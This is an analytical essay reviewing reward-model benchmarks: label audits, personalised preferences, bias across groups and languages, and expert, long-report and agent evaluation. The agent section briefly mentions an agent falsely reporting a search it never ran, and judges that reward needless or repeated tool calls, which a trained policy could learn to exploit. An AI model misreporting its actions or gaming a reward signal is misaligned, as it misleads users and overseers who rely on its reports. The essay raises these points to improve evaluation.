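The result of an audit of human labels can depend heavily on who judges them. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and measured how showing a language model each of these, with its label, changed the model's confidence in the original pair's label. They selected the 450 pairs with the most unusual results. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each selected pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged whether either label was objectively wrong.

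Gemini confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has been drinking asks whether they can drive. The human labeller preferred a reply that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that recommends a bus or an Uber. Song and colleagues then gave the same comparisons to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

Gemini found an error in 38% of the comparisons, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Any two judges agreed on 60% to 68% of the comparisons. If agreement means giving the same yes-or-no verdict, judges who found errors at random at these same rates would agree 54% to 57% of the time, so the real judges agreed only slightly more often than chance.

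This makes the total number of errors very uncertain. Gemini also flagged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, which would mean about 1,570 errors in the whole test set if all of these were real errors. If a unanimous vote confirmed only a fifth of them, as in the selected set, the error rate would be about 4%.

Land and Bikel relied on one model's verdicts, so a second judge might lower their 81% considerably. The verdicts on their top 200 are probably more reliable, because judging whether a function returns the wrong value leaves less room for opinion than judging a reply to someone who has been drinking.

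### Is it still worth building on older benchmarks?

Reusing old datasets is the easiest way to cover more kinds of request, and these audits don't show that new material has better labels. They flagged a larger share of labels in RewardBench 2, which mostly uses new prompts, than in the first RewardBench. This is partly because almost half of the first benchmark is code and maths, where few labels look wrong. RewardBench 2 also compares each chosen answer with three rejected ones, so there are more chances for a rejected answer to be better than the chosen one.

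The stronger argument against reuse is that benchmarks built from the same source share its labeling errors. A reward model that has learned those errors will score well on all these benchmarks, so good results on several of them provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

A designer who adds old datasets for breadth should therefore plan to check them again. The open-ended chat items that a broad benchmark needs have some of the highest flagged shares, while maths has some of the lowest. The check takes little work once a leaderboard has stored every model's answer to every item. For RewardBench 2, a reviewer would have to read 139 items instead of 1,373. Even a few corrections can matter because, as *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out, one or two poor items can determine the order of the top models.

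Deleting every flagged item automatically would be a mistake. The method assumes that a single ability explains performance on every kind of item, but a reward model may be good at judging tone and poor at maths. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a related method, based on correlations between results on different items, can narrow what a test measures. Items on which strong models share a weakness would be among the first deleted, and developers need those items most. People should read the flagged items, correct the clear errors and mark the debatable ones as ties. Recording where each item came from would also make it possible to apply corrections to GSM8K or MMLU-Pro in the benchmarks that copied from them.

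## What counts as correct when people want different answers?

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot what armed robbery is, and each compares a two-sentence legal definition with a long, chatty explanation. Sixty prefer the definition and 40 prefer the explanation, so a benchmark that goes by majority vote marks the definition as the preferred answer. That label is right if the 40 misread something. But if the 60 are law students and the 40 are teenagers, nobody has made a mistake, and the label is wrong for the teenagers.

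A 60–40 split in votes can come from random mistakes or from differences in taste. Asking the same people again would help to tell which. If everyone had the same preference but voted against it at random 40% of the time, a person's two votes would match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If the split reflects taste, the two votes would nearly always match.

The majority label also omits how close the vote was. If 60 of 100 people prefer one answer, training on all 100 votes with the Bradley-Terry formula leads to a gap of log(60/40) = 0.41 points between the two answers. Training on the majority label alone keeps widening the gap, because every increase makes that label more probable.

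Best-of-N sampling always returns the higher-scoring answer, so even the accurate gap of 0.41 doesn't help the teenagers. To serve both groups, a reward model has to predict which answer each person wants. Designers have responded by accepting several answers as right, writing the preference into the prompt, or attaching a profile of the user.

### Accepting several right answers

The ties domain of RewardBench 2 contains questions with several right answers, such as questions about the colours of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two checks. The next table shows both checks for three invented reward models.

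| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Violet | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest right answer minus highest wrong one | 3.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Highest right answer minus lowest right one | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| All right answers above all wrong ones? | Yes | Yes | No |
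| Right-wrong gap larger? | Yes | No | No |

Model B puts the answers in an acceptable order, but the gap between its scores for red and violet is nine times as large as the gap between its scores for violet and pink. Training on these scores would push a policy model much more strongly towards always saying "red" than away from saying "pink".

LMUnit, an LLM judge, has the best score among the leading models, at 90.6. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the benchmark overall, scores 81.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 67.2. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on both of their preference datasets, one built on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model scored 60.6, and one built on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 83.1. But a high score doesn't require a large model, since one built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87.6. Differences of a few points mean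 little because there are only 102 questions.

The method suits questions where the person asking would accept any correct answer. The law students and the teenagers need different explanations of armed robbery, so giving both explanations the same score would leave each group with an even chance of getting the one that doesn't suit them.

### Writing the preference into the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark in which each answer is best for a different request. They filtered 5,551 prompts from seven existing datasets down to 3,371 and turned these into 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

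For each instance, language models write four answers in different styles. A style has a level from 1 to 5 on each of five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two of the four styles must differ by at least eight levels in total. In the paper's armed-robbery example, one answer is highly formal, terse, semi-technical, strictly objective and loosely structured. Another is casual, verbose, non-technical, highly subjective and rigorously structured. The two styles differ by 4 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 17 levels.

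A language model then reads all four answers and writes a request to suit each one. The request for the formal answer comes from someone preparing legal documents, and the request for the casual answer comes from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each request bring the total to 12 prompts per instance. For each prompt, the answer in the matching style is chosen and the other three are rejected.

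This design cancels out a reward model's general tendency to score some answers higher than others. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time. Its top-ranked answer would win all three comparisons when it was the chosen answer, and the others, in their turns, would win two, one and none. The model would therefore be right on half of the pairs. RewardBench has no such safeguard against a model that scores polished answers higher whatever the prompt.

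| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| A model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random scores | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The two LLM judges are about as accurate as the reward model, but rephrasing the request usually changes their ranking. The model that ignores the prompt is highly consistent, so high consistency alone doesn't show that a model ranks responses well. Two DPO-trained models kept the same ranking 56% and 59% of the time but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly.

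Two language models reviewed the answers and requests, a third settled disagreements, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the instances themselves. Inspecting finished items is a weaker check than asking people to choose the best answer without seeing the label. This matters because some of the styles are odd. For example, one of the armed-robbery answers is deliberately fragmented, and its request asks in a friendly tone for an easy explanation. Many people who typed that request would prefer a well-organised answer, so a reward model that agrees with them may lose a point unfairly. Having people take the same test would show how much of the 51% shortfall in best-of-4 accuracy is due to the models' errors.

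The benchmark is also entirely in English, and its five scales leave out the user's culture and background.

### Attaching a user profile

People often don't spell out what they want. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, from a dataset for personalised question answering. The questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with a profile of up to ten relevant earlier posts by the user and a rubric of about five things the user wants the answer to address.

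Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer with the rubric in view and the rejected answer with instructions to avoid it. In one example, the rubric includes communication with a supervisor, so the chosen answer encourages the user to start a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one gives only technical advice.

Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers regenerated the answers that the annotators criticised, in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

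| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

The rubric accounts for most of the difference, not all of it as the paper says. Rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful, by 0.67 points on society and culture, and a reward model could detect that without knowing anything about the user.

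In the main test, Ma and colleagues withhold the user's profile because ordinary reward models have never learned to use one. The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. GPT-5.1 was right on 65% to 71%. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to an overlap between what these users want and what most people want. The headline score therefore mainly measures a model's general good sense and provides little evidence of its ability to adapt to a person.

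Pasting the user's raw profile into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first turn the profile into a predicted rubric restored accuracy to its original level and often raised it further. When the researchers fine-tuned five kinds of personalised reward model on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding the profile helped in 12 of 15 comparisons, though mostly by only a few points. Gemini 3 Flash judged 98% to 99% of pairs correctly when given the true rubric, so the hard part is working out what the user wants.

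### Are constructed preferences too clean?

In both benchmarks, a language model wrote the answers to fit or miss a known target. Real users leave out much of what they want, change their minds, and may like an answer for a reason that no rubric lists. The annotators in Personalized RewardBench checked the answers against a rubric, but the users never said which answer they preferred. Gemini's near-perfect score with the rubric shows that the labels follow the rubric, but it doesn't show whether the users would agree with them.

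Some evidence suggests that users might not always prefer the personalised answer. In the study of chatbot memory described earlier, LLM judges and reward models chose it more often than users did. A benchmark that always labels the personalised answer as correct would give higher scores to reward models that choose it too often.

The way a benchmark is built can also leave stylistic cues to the chosen answer. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how often each answer used 150 common function words, and it picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. They treat this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. But the classifier's 65% on arts questions is about what GPT-5.1 scored, although the classifier had the advantage of training on part of the benchmark. More reassuringly, paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

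One defence of constructed preferences is that someone can check the answer. If a reward model disagrees with one Arena voter, nobody can say whether the model misjudged the request or the voter has unusual tastes. But if it prefers a chatty explanation for a lawyer who asked for a precise definition, it is clearly wrong. These benchmarks are therefore useful for ruling models out, since a reward model that misses a preference stated in the prompt is unlikely to infer one from old posts. Passing is weaker evidence, so a developer of a personalised product would still need to ask some users to judge answers to their own questions, preferably twice.

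### Do better reward models treat groups more fairly?

In some tests of social bias, the correct result is also a tie. WinoGender uses sentences that are identical except for a pronoun, so a fair reward model should not consistently score the male or female version higher. StereoSet offers two continuations of a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned these and other datasets into pairs and tested 27 models, five of them in depth. They report log-odds, which the next table converts into percentages for one of those five, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

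| Type of stereotype | StereoSet pairs | Model prefers the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

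Ghazaryan and Dönmez then compared the results with scores on the first RewardBench for the 24 models that had them:

| Measure | Rank correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on tests of safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Size of gender bias on WinoGender | −0.09 |

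A high RewardBench score goes with less racial and religious stereotyping, but is a poor guide to gender stereotyping. The gender correlation of −0.37 isn't statistically significant, and it is +0.18 among the 13 dedicated reward models, so it doesn't show that better models are more sexist. The race and religion results also need care, because they come mostly from differences between model families and disappear within families.

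Different tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM had almost no preference between male and female versions on WinoGender, but it chose the gender stereotype in 67% of StereoSet pairs. Avoiding stereotypes can also mean choosing irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one 56% of the time. That fell to about 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so the result reflects the wording of the test as much as the model.

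### Which languages and populations does a benchmark cover?

Frick and colleagues report that PPE has 8,842 pairs in English, 1,823 in Chinese, 1,779 in Russian, 568 in German, 338 in Korean and 321 in Japanese. For a reward model that is right 75% of the time, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points in Chinese and 5 in Japanese. The six languages they list don't include Hindi or Arabic. The prompts also differ between languages, so a low score in Korean could be because Korean voters asked harder questions.

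M-RewardBench avoids that problem by translating one set of items, from the first RewardBench, into 22 other languages. *mR3*, a 2025 paper on multilingual reward models, notes that existing models still do worse outside English, although *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models beat M-RewardBench's original baselines.

A reward model can have good accuracy in every language and still score the same content higher in some languages than in others, which is a serious problem. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight reward models and LLM judges the same content in 23 languages. Scores were highest in languages such as Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic and lowest in those such as English, French and Italian. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web pages was −0.81.

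This kind of shift shows up when answers are judged against a fixed cut-off, but not in pairwise accuracy. The Skywork model from the table on stereotypes ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but the same cut-off accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad answer, which went along with the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A safety filter with one cut-off for all languages would therefore let more harmful text through in Ukrainian. A separate cut-off for each language would help, but users can get around it by mixing languages. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English.

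Translated benchmarks also keep the original questions, which may have little to do with life elsewhere. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark with 8,576 prompts about common knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures. Language models wrote the chosen answers using notes on the right culture and the rejected ones using mismatched notes. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed on more than 80%.

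The best reward model depends heavily on the language. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 77.5% in English and 64.3% in Vietnamese, while Qwen3-235B, used as an LLM judge, scores 71.5% in English and 78.4% in Vietnamese. Zhang and colleagues also found that M-RewardBench scores poorly predicted which reward models helped policy models on cultural tasks.

A language is still a rough stand-in for a population. CARB treats Spanish as one culture, though some twenty countries speak it, and an English-speaking teenager may want different answers from an English-speaking pensioner. PRISM, a dataset that records its annotators' backgrounds, makes it possible to study narrower groups. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) grouped PRISM's conversations by the annotators' location and age and examined how a language model represented the answers internally.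 Chosen and rejected answers were clearly separate before the model was trained to follow instructions and preferences, but the separation was much weaker or absent afterwards. The paper suggests that aligning a model with one set of preferences makes it worse at recognising others, which would be a reason not to use such models to label answers for everyone.

The values questions were the hardest part of CARB. They come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion and family. People within a country also disagree about these matters, so a benchmark that allows one right answer per culture can again count the views of the 40% as wrong, this time on a national scale.

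## Can a general benchmark cover expert work and AI agents?

Many benchmark labels come from people or language models that read two short answers and pick one. This works less well when the choice depends on specialist knowledge. For example, a teenager can tell whether an explanation of armed robbery is too dry, but probably not whether it gets the law right. It also works less well when each answer runs to ten pages, or when the labeler has to judge a series of actions by an AI agent, such as searching for flights, misreading an error message and booking the wrong day.

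General collections do contain some expert questions. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 103,575 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3 and found 7,034 medical ones, or 7%. The preference labels mostly reflected ordinary users' judgment, so the researchers had three physicians relabel each pair. The physicians matched the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time.

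Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. But the figures would be almost exactly the same if everyone shared one standard and made random mistakes, physicians 18% of the time and users 31% of the time. Either way, the users' votes are a weak test of whether a reward model can judge medical advice.

### Law

*LegalRewardBench* has 1,331 pairs on Chinese law, covering 41 task types at five levels. The prompts for writing tasks are on average 27 times as long as those for knowledge questions because they include case materials. The table shows how often two annotators agreed in a blind check and how accurate the best LLM judge and the best conventional reward model were.

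| Level | Pairs | Example of a task | Annotators' agreement | Claude Opus 4.7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | Reciting an article of a statute | 76.2% | 91.8% | 77.1% |
| Understanding | 228 | Extracting a timeline from a case | 70.0% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| Analysis | 377 | Identifying the disputed issues | 64.7% | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| Decision | 296 | Predicting a prison sentence | 76.2% | 87.5% | 79.7% |
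| Writing | 124 | Drafting an indictment | 96.2% | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| All | 1,331 | | 79.2% | 86.9% | 78.1% |

The designers collected answers from about 30 language models, and annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task. For sentence prediction, a rule gives each answer 100 points minus one for each month between the predicted sentence and the reference sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most other answers, each against its task's rubric. The designers then formed pairs of answers with a clear gap in score, and five master's students in law checked them. This took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept.

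One exam question shows why the students were needed, because a layperson could easily prefer the rejected answer for its tidier layout. A company hasn't paid a 70,000 yuan fine, and the user asks what the authority should do. Both answers recommend a written demand and then an application to the court. The rejected answer sets this out in three steps but describes the daily surcharge only as limited to a certain proportion of the fine. The chosen answer is a dense paragraph, but it gives the actual figure, 3% a day, and the cap on the total.

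In the blind check, two annotators agreed on 79% of pairs, or 84% if ties are left out. If both make independent mistakes at the same rate, 84% agreement means each is wrong about 9% of the time. The figures for individual levels are much less certain. For example, 11 matches out of 17 would give the 64.7% reported for analysis, with a margin of error of about 23 points. The sample size is also unclear. The designers describe the sample as 5% of the pairs, which would be 67, but the published percentages are only possible with at least 95. They may have drawn the sample before discarding the pairs that failed the students' check.

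The 96.2% for writing may be the least informative result, even though it looks like the best. Because the writing tasks are so long, annotators following the guidelines see the automatic scorer's reasoning to help them compare the drafts. If the blind check followed the same guidelines, both annotators had read the same reasoning before choosing.

Fourteen general language models did better than the best conventional reward model, whereas a conventional model leads RewardBench 2. Legal training didn't help much. LegalOne-8B, a language model built for legal work, scored 74.7% as a judge, slightly below the general-purpose Qwen3-8B at 75.7%, and scored close to chance on the writing tasks.

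Showing the judge a reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. Qwen3-8B reached 82.3% with reference answers, compared with 79.0% when trained as a judge on 39,000 legal preference pairs and 73.0% when trained on them as a conventional reward model. Part of the difficulty is evidently missing legal knowledge, which a developer who has reference answers can supply directly. However, the older Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better as a trained reward model than with reference answers.

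### Research reports

*DeepResearch RewardBench* tests whether models can rank long reports written by AI systems that search the web. Most reports run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and a few exceed 10,000. The benchmark has 331 items built from 866 reports: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. Its questions and scoring rubrics come from two existing tests. It includes only items whose reports differ in length by no more than 10%, so a judge gains little by favouring longer reports, and it excludes items with large gaps in score.

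On one of the two source tests, a report's score is the weighted share of expert-written points that it covers:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of point i, and cᵢ is 1 if the report covers it and 0 otherwise. In one example, the question is whether small language models learn to reason better through reinforcement learning or through distillation (copying a larger model). Its nine points have a total weight of 18. The chosen report covers points worth 10 and scores 0.56, while the rejected one covers points worth 6 and scores 0.33.

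All three LLM judges whose errors the designers studied preferred the rejected report, which cites 32 sources, some of them recent, and gives experimental results. The chosen report relies on one older model and a blog, but it ranks higher because the rubric puts a third of its weight on explaining why distillation works better. An expert may well consider that the most important part of the question, but a user who wanted current evidence would agree with the judges.

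Other errors are plainly the judges' fault. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave a film's takings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so this is about $2.1 billion, a real box-office record. Two judges misread it as 154.46 billion yuan and called the figure a fabrication in the chosen report but not in the rejected one.

LLM judges again did better than conventional reward models, with a best average of 78.9% against 63.8%. When the judges scored each report separately instead of comparing two side by side, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points, mainly because they gave so many reports an 80 or an 85. An LLM judge's accuracy in comparisons therefore may not hold when it scores long reports individually.

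### Agents that use tools

An agent's trajectory consists of the user's messages, the agent's replies, its calls to software tools and what the tools returned. *Aligning Agents via Planning* introduces Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of trajectories. They cover planning (484 pairs), recovering from errors (361), recognising when the available tools can't help (275) and refusing unsafe requests (51). The longest trajectory has 64 turns.

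An agent's final message often isn't enough to tell which trajectory is better. The agent may report a successful search that it never ran, or repeat a failed call five times before trying something else. To make near-misses, the designers took a high-scoring trajectory, kept the tool calls and results unchanged, and had a language model make the text shown to the user worse in one respect. For example, the agent might go back to a budget that the user has since changed. A judge that only checks whether the tools ran properly would miss such errors.

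A panel of LLM judges gave each trajectory three scores from 1 to 5, and the designers used the median. When the scores were two or more points apart, or the judges disagreed about a serious fault, the trajectory went to further review, and the designers dropped it if doubt remained. A separate check then compared the two trajectories in each pair directly. The paper lists only two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the three scores were probably less independent than scores from three different models would be.

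Qwen-Plus, an LLM judge, had the highest average accuracy at 70.0%, followed closely by the conventional reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 69.2%. Accuracy varied widely across tasks. GPT-5 was right on 84.8% of the safety pairs but only 45.8% of the hardest planning pairs, while conventional reward models scored between 49% and 59% on safety. In one safety case, an agent gives a user many turns of legitimate help with a hospital's computer system, and then the user asks for a script to switch off a badge check. The agent should refuse, but judges often missed a violation at the end of a long, helpful conversation.

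Judges also tended to give higher scores to agents that made needless tool calls, and to give credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. A policy model trained on such scores could learn to waste time and money. Accuracy dropped sharply on inputs above 32,000 tokens, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. The longest single trajectory has about 29,600 tokens, so few pairs can be that long, and some of the drop may be noise. The safety results are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 10 points for GPT-5, yet each safety pair counts seven times as much towards the average as an error-recovery pair.

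### What does agreement among experts show?

The agreement figures for expert labels depend heavily on what the annotators had seen before they chose.

| Material | Agreement | What the annotators had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat answers | 70% between any two physicians | Nothing beyond their training |
| Legal answers | 79%, or 84% without ties | A rubric, and for writing tasks the automatic scorer's reasoning |
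| Agent trajectories | Kappa of 0.71 (planning) to 0.86 (safety) | A rubric |
| Research reports, before discussion | 63% | A rubric |
| Research reports, after discussion | About 85% | A rubric and one another's arguments |
| Steps in medical reasoning | 84.7% | Labels proposed by a computer system |

For the research reports, three annotators who had or were studying for PhDs ranked each set separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. Discussion can improve labels, because one annotator may point out an invented citation that another missed. But a hesitant annotator may also give way to a confident one. Both raise the agreement rate, but only the first makes the label more accurate. If two annotators always deferred to the third, agreement after discussion would be 100%, but the labels would only reflect the third annotator's opinion.

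The 63% is therefore the better guide to how reliable an individual's ranking is, though the paper doesn't define it precisely. Assuming every item was a pair, each annotator would be wrong about 25% of the time if the figure is the average agreement between two annotators, or about 14% if it is the share of items on which all three agreed. The 85% mostly measures how many disputes the group could settle. The designers discarded the items that remained in dispute, which makes the remaining labels more defensible but removes the reports that experts find hardest to rank. To test whether discussion helped, they could give the same reports to a second group of three and see how often the two groups reached the same verdict.

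Working separately doesn't guarantee independent labels either. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the faulty step in medical reasoning, two physicians each reviewed 1,000 cases without seeing the other's work. Both started from the same proposed labels, which stood unless the physician changed them, so they would have agreed perfectly if both had skimmed the cases and accepted every proposal.

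The kappas for agent trajectories come from independent choices, before a third annotator settled disagreements, so they are good evidence that people can apply the rubrics consistently. But they measure only how well the annotators agreed with each other, not how often either agreed with the LLM panel that set the labels. Kappa also depends on the mix of items. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found high raw agreement among physicians but lower chance-corrected agreement on answers from weak models, because nearly all of those answers were wrong.

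Language models can agree with experts about as much as experts agree with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries of medical information, rechecked 3,000 examples from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681. A model could get this result by applying a written rubric more consistently than physicians do, without knowing more medicine. The result supports using models to apply rubrics at scale, with experts still writing them.

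### Role-play has its own standards

Casual uses can have specialised standards too. Many people who chat with fictional characters want replies that stay in character and move the story along. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of seven such abilities, including changing scene smoothly and refusing a request without dropping the role. From an initial pool of 1,000 pairs of replies, an automatic filter left 713 and three annotators kept 172, so clear differences in quality seem to be rare or hard to agree on. The published percentages suggest that the whole benchmark has about 430 pairs.

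On the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*, the best general reward model scored 70.6% and the best proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, scored 69.3%. Ding and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 88.3%. Its training data came from some of the same role-play collections and followed similar annotation criteria, so part of its lead probably comes from being trained on this team's idea of a good reply. Even so, an 18-point gap suggests that these preferences are consistent enough to learn and that general training data mostly omits them.

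### Do rankings on general benchmarks carry over?

There is little direct evidence on whether a general benchmark can cover expert work and AI agents. *DeepResearch RewardBench* reports a strong correlation between models' scores on its benchmark and on both versions of RewardBench, but shows it in a chart without giving a coefficient. Four of the 19 models it tests do little or no better than guessing. Including such models can produce a high correlation even if the benchmarks rank the better models in a completely different order.

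The published results allow a rough check. The table shows four reward models with scores on RewardBench 2 and at least one specialised test:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Law | Research reports | Agents | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 70.9 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 78.1 | – | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | – | – | 52.8 | – |
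| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 71.4 | 59.8 | – | – |

The top-scoring model on RewardBench 2 scores lower than the Qwen model from the same family on all three specialised tests that include both. The difference is negligible on agents and near the margin of error on role-play, but the seven-point gap on law is too large to be chance. The top-scoring model may be an unusual case, because it matched so many wrong labels in Land and Bikel's audit. The other two models in the table with law scores rank in the same order on law as on RewardBench 2, but two models are too few to show a pattern.

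Results on one specialised test don't reliably predict results on another either. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranked first among conventional reward models on agent tasks, but 12th of 17 open models on role-play, with a score of 58.5%. A general benchmark can probably rule out weak reward models for specialised work, but these results don't show that it can pick the best one.

### One broad benchmark or several narrow ones?

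Specialised benchmarks can have better labels, because their designers can write rubrics for a single field and hire people who understand it. But specialisation doesn't guarantee better labels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) present a second benchmark called LegalRewardBench, with 1,220 pairs labelled entirely by a language model. When they rebuilt the pairs from other models' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner. This shows that the models mostly agree with each other, but they may all misread the law in the same way.

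Expert labels are also expensive, although published costs vary widely. Lyu and colleagues paid physicians $15,173 for 632 hours, or about $2.16 per pair. If those hours cover all the work, the physicians spent an average of only 5.4 minutes per pair on three separate preference choices and at least two reviews of the rubric. The Chinese legal benchmark took 25 minutes per pair. At that rate, labeling 1,331 pairs in each of ten fields would take 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A general benchmark can cover those ten fields for far less, but it would have few items in each, and its labels may not be much better than the users' votes on medical questions.

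A broad benchmark makes it easier to compare results across kinds of request, provided that it builds and scores all its items in the same way. Scores from separate benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Guessing would score 50% on the legal and agent pairs, but only about 36% on the research reports, where many items have three or four candidates. Even with the same guessing rate, an average of 70% on agents and 87% on law doesn't show that judging agents is harder, since the agent benchmark's designers may have chosen pairs that are closer in quality.

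Narrow benchmarks also leave gaps between them. Franzone and colleagues drew all their pairs from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The pairs test whether a reward model prefers answers supported by the supplied documents, or an admission of ignorance when the documents don't contain the answer. The Chinese benchmark covers far more types of legal task but doesn't test these preferences directly. Some of the skill seems to transfer, as models trained mainly on the Victorian pairs improved by up to 16.2 points on questions about American housing law. But neither legal benchmark includes tool use, and Plan-RewardBench has no dedicated legal category, so someone building an agent that searches case files and drafts pleadings would have to collect trajectories from their own agent and pay lawyers to compare them.

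## Do benchmarks with broader coverage predict how well trained models turn out?

Developers use reward-model benchmarks to avoid the expense of training a policy model with every candidate reward model. This works only if higher scores go with better downstream performance, meaning better answers when the reward model is used to train the policy model or select its output. To check this, researchers use several reward models in the same way on the same policy model and measure how closely answer quality follows the benchmark scores.

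Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, while Spearman's rank correlation compares only the two orders:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of reward models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the benchmark's top model out of eight finishes last in practice, and the other seven each move up a place. The correlation is then 1 − 6 × 56 / 504 = 0.33 instead of 1, so a large change in one model's rank can decide whether a benchmark looks useful.

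Small samples also leave wide margins of error. A correlation of 0.77 over nine models has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. For a correlation of 0.87 over 113 models, the interval is 0.82 to 0.91.

### Selecting the best answer

Best-of-N sampling is an easier test because it doesn't require training a policy model. Zhou and colleagues used it to validate RMB. Each conventional reward model picked one of five answers to every prompt in four outside tests: the standard and harder versions of MixEval (a mixture of 18 tasks with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and AdvBench (harmful requests). The five answers came either from a single language model or from five small models of similar ability. RMB's rankings of the reward models correlated positively with the results, while those of the first RewardBench correlated poorly.

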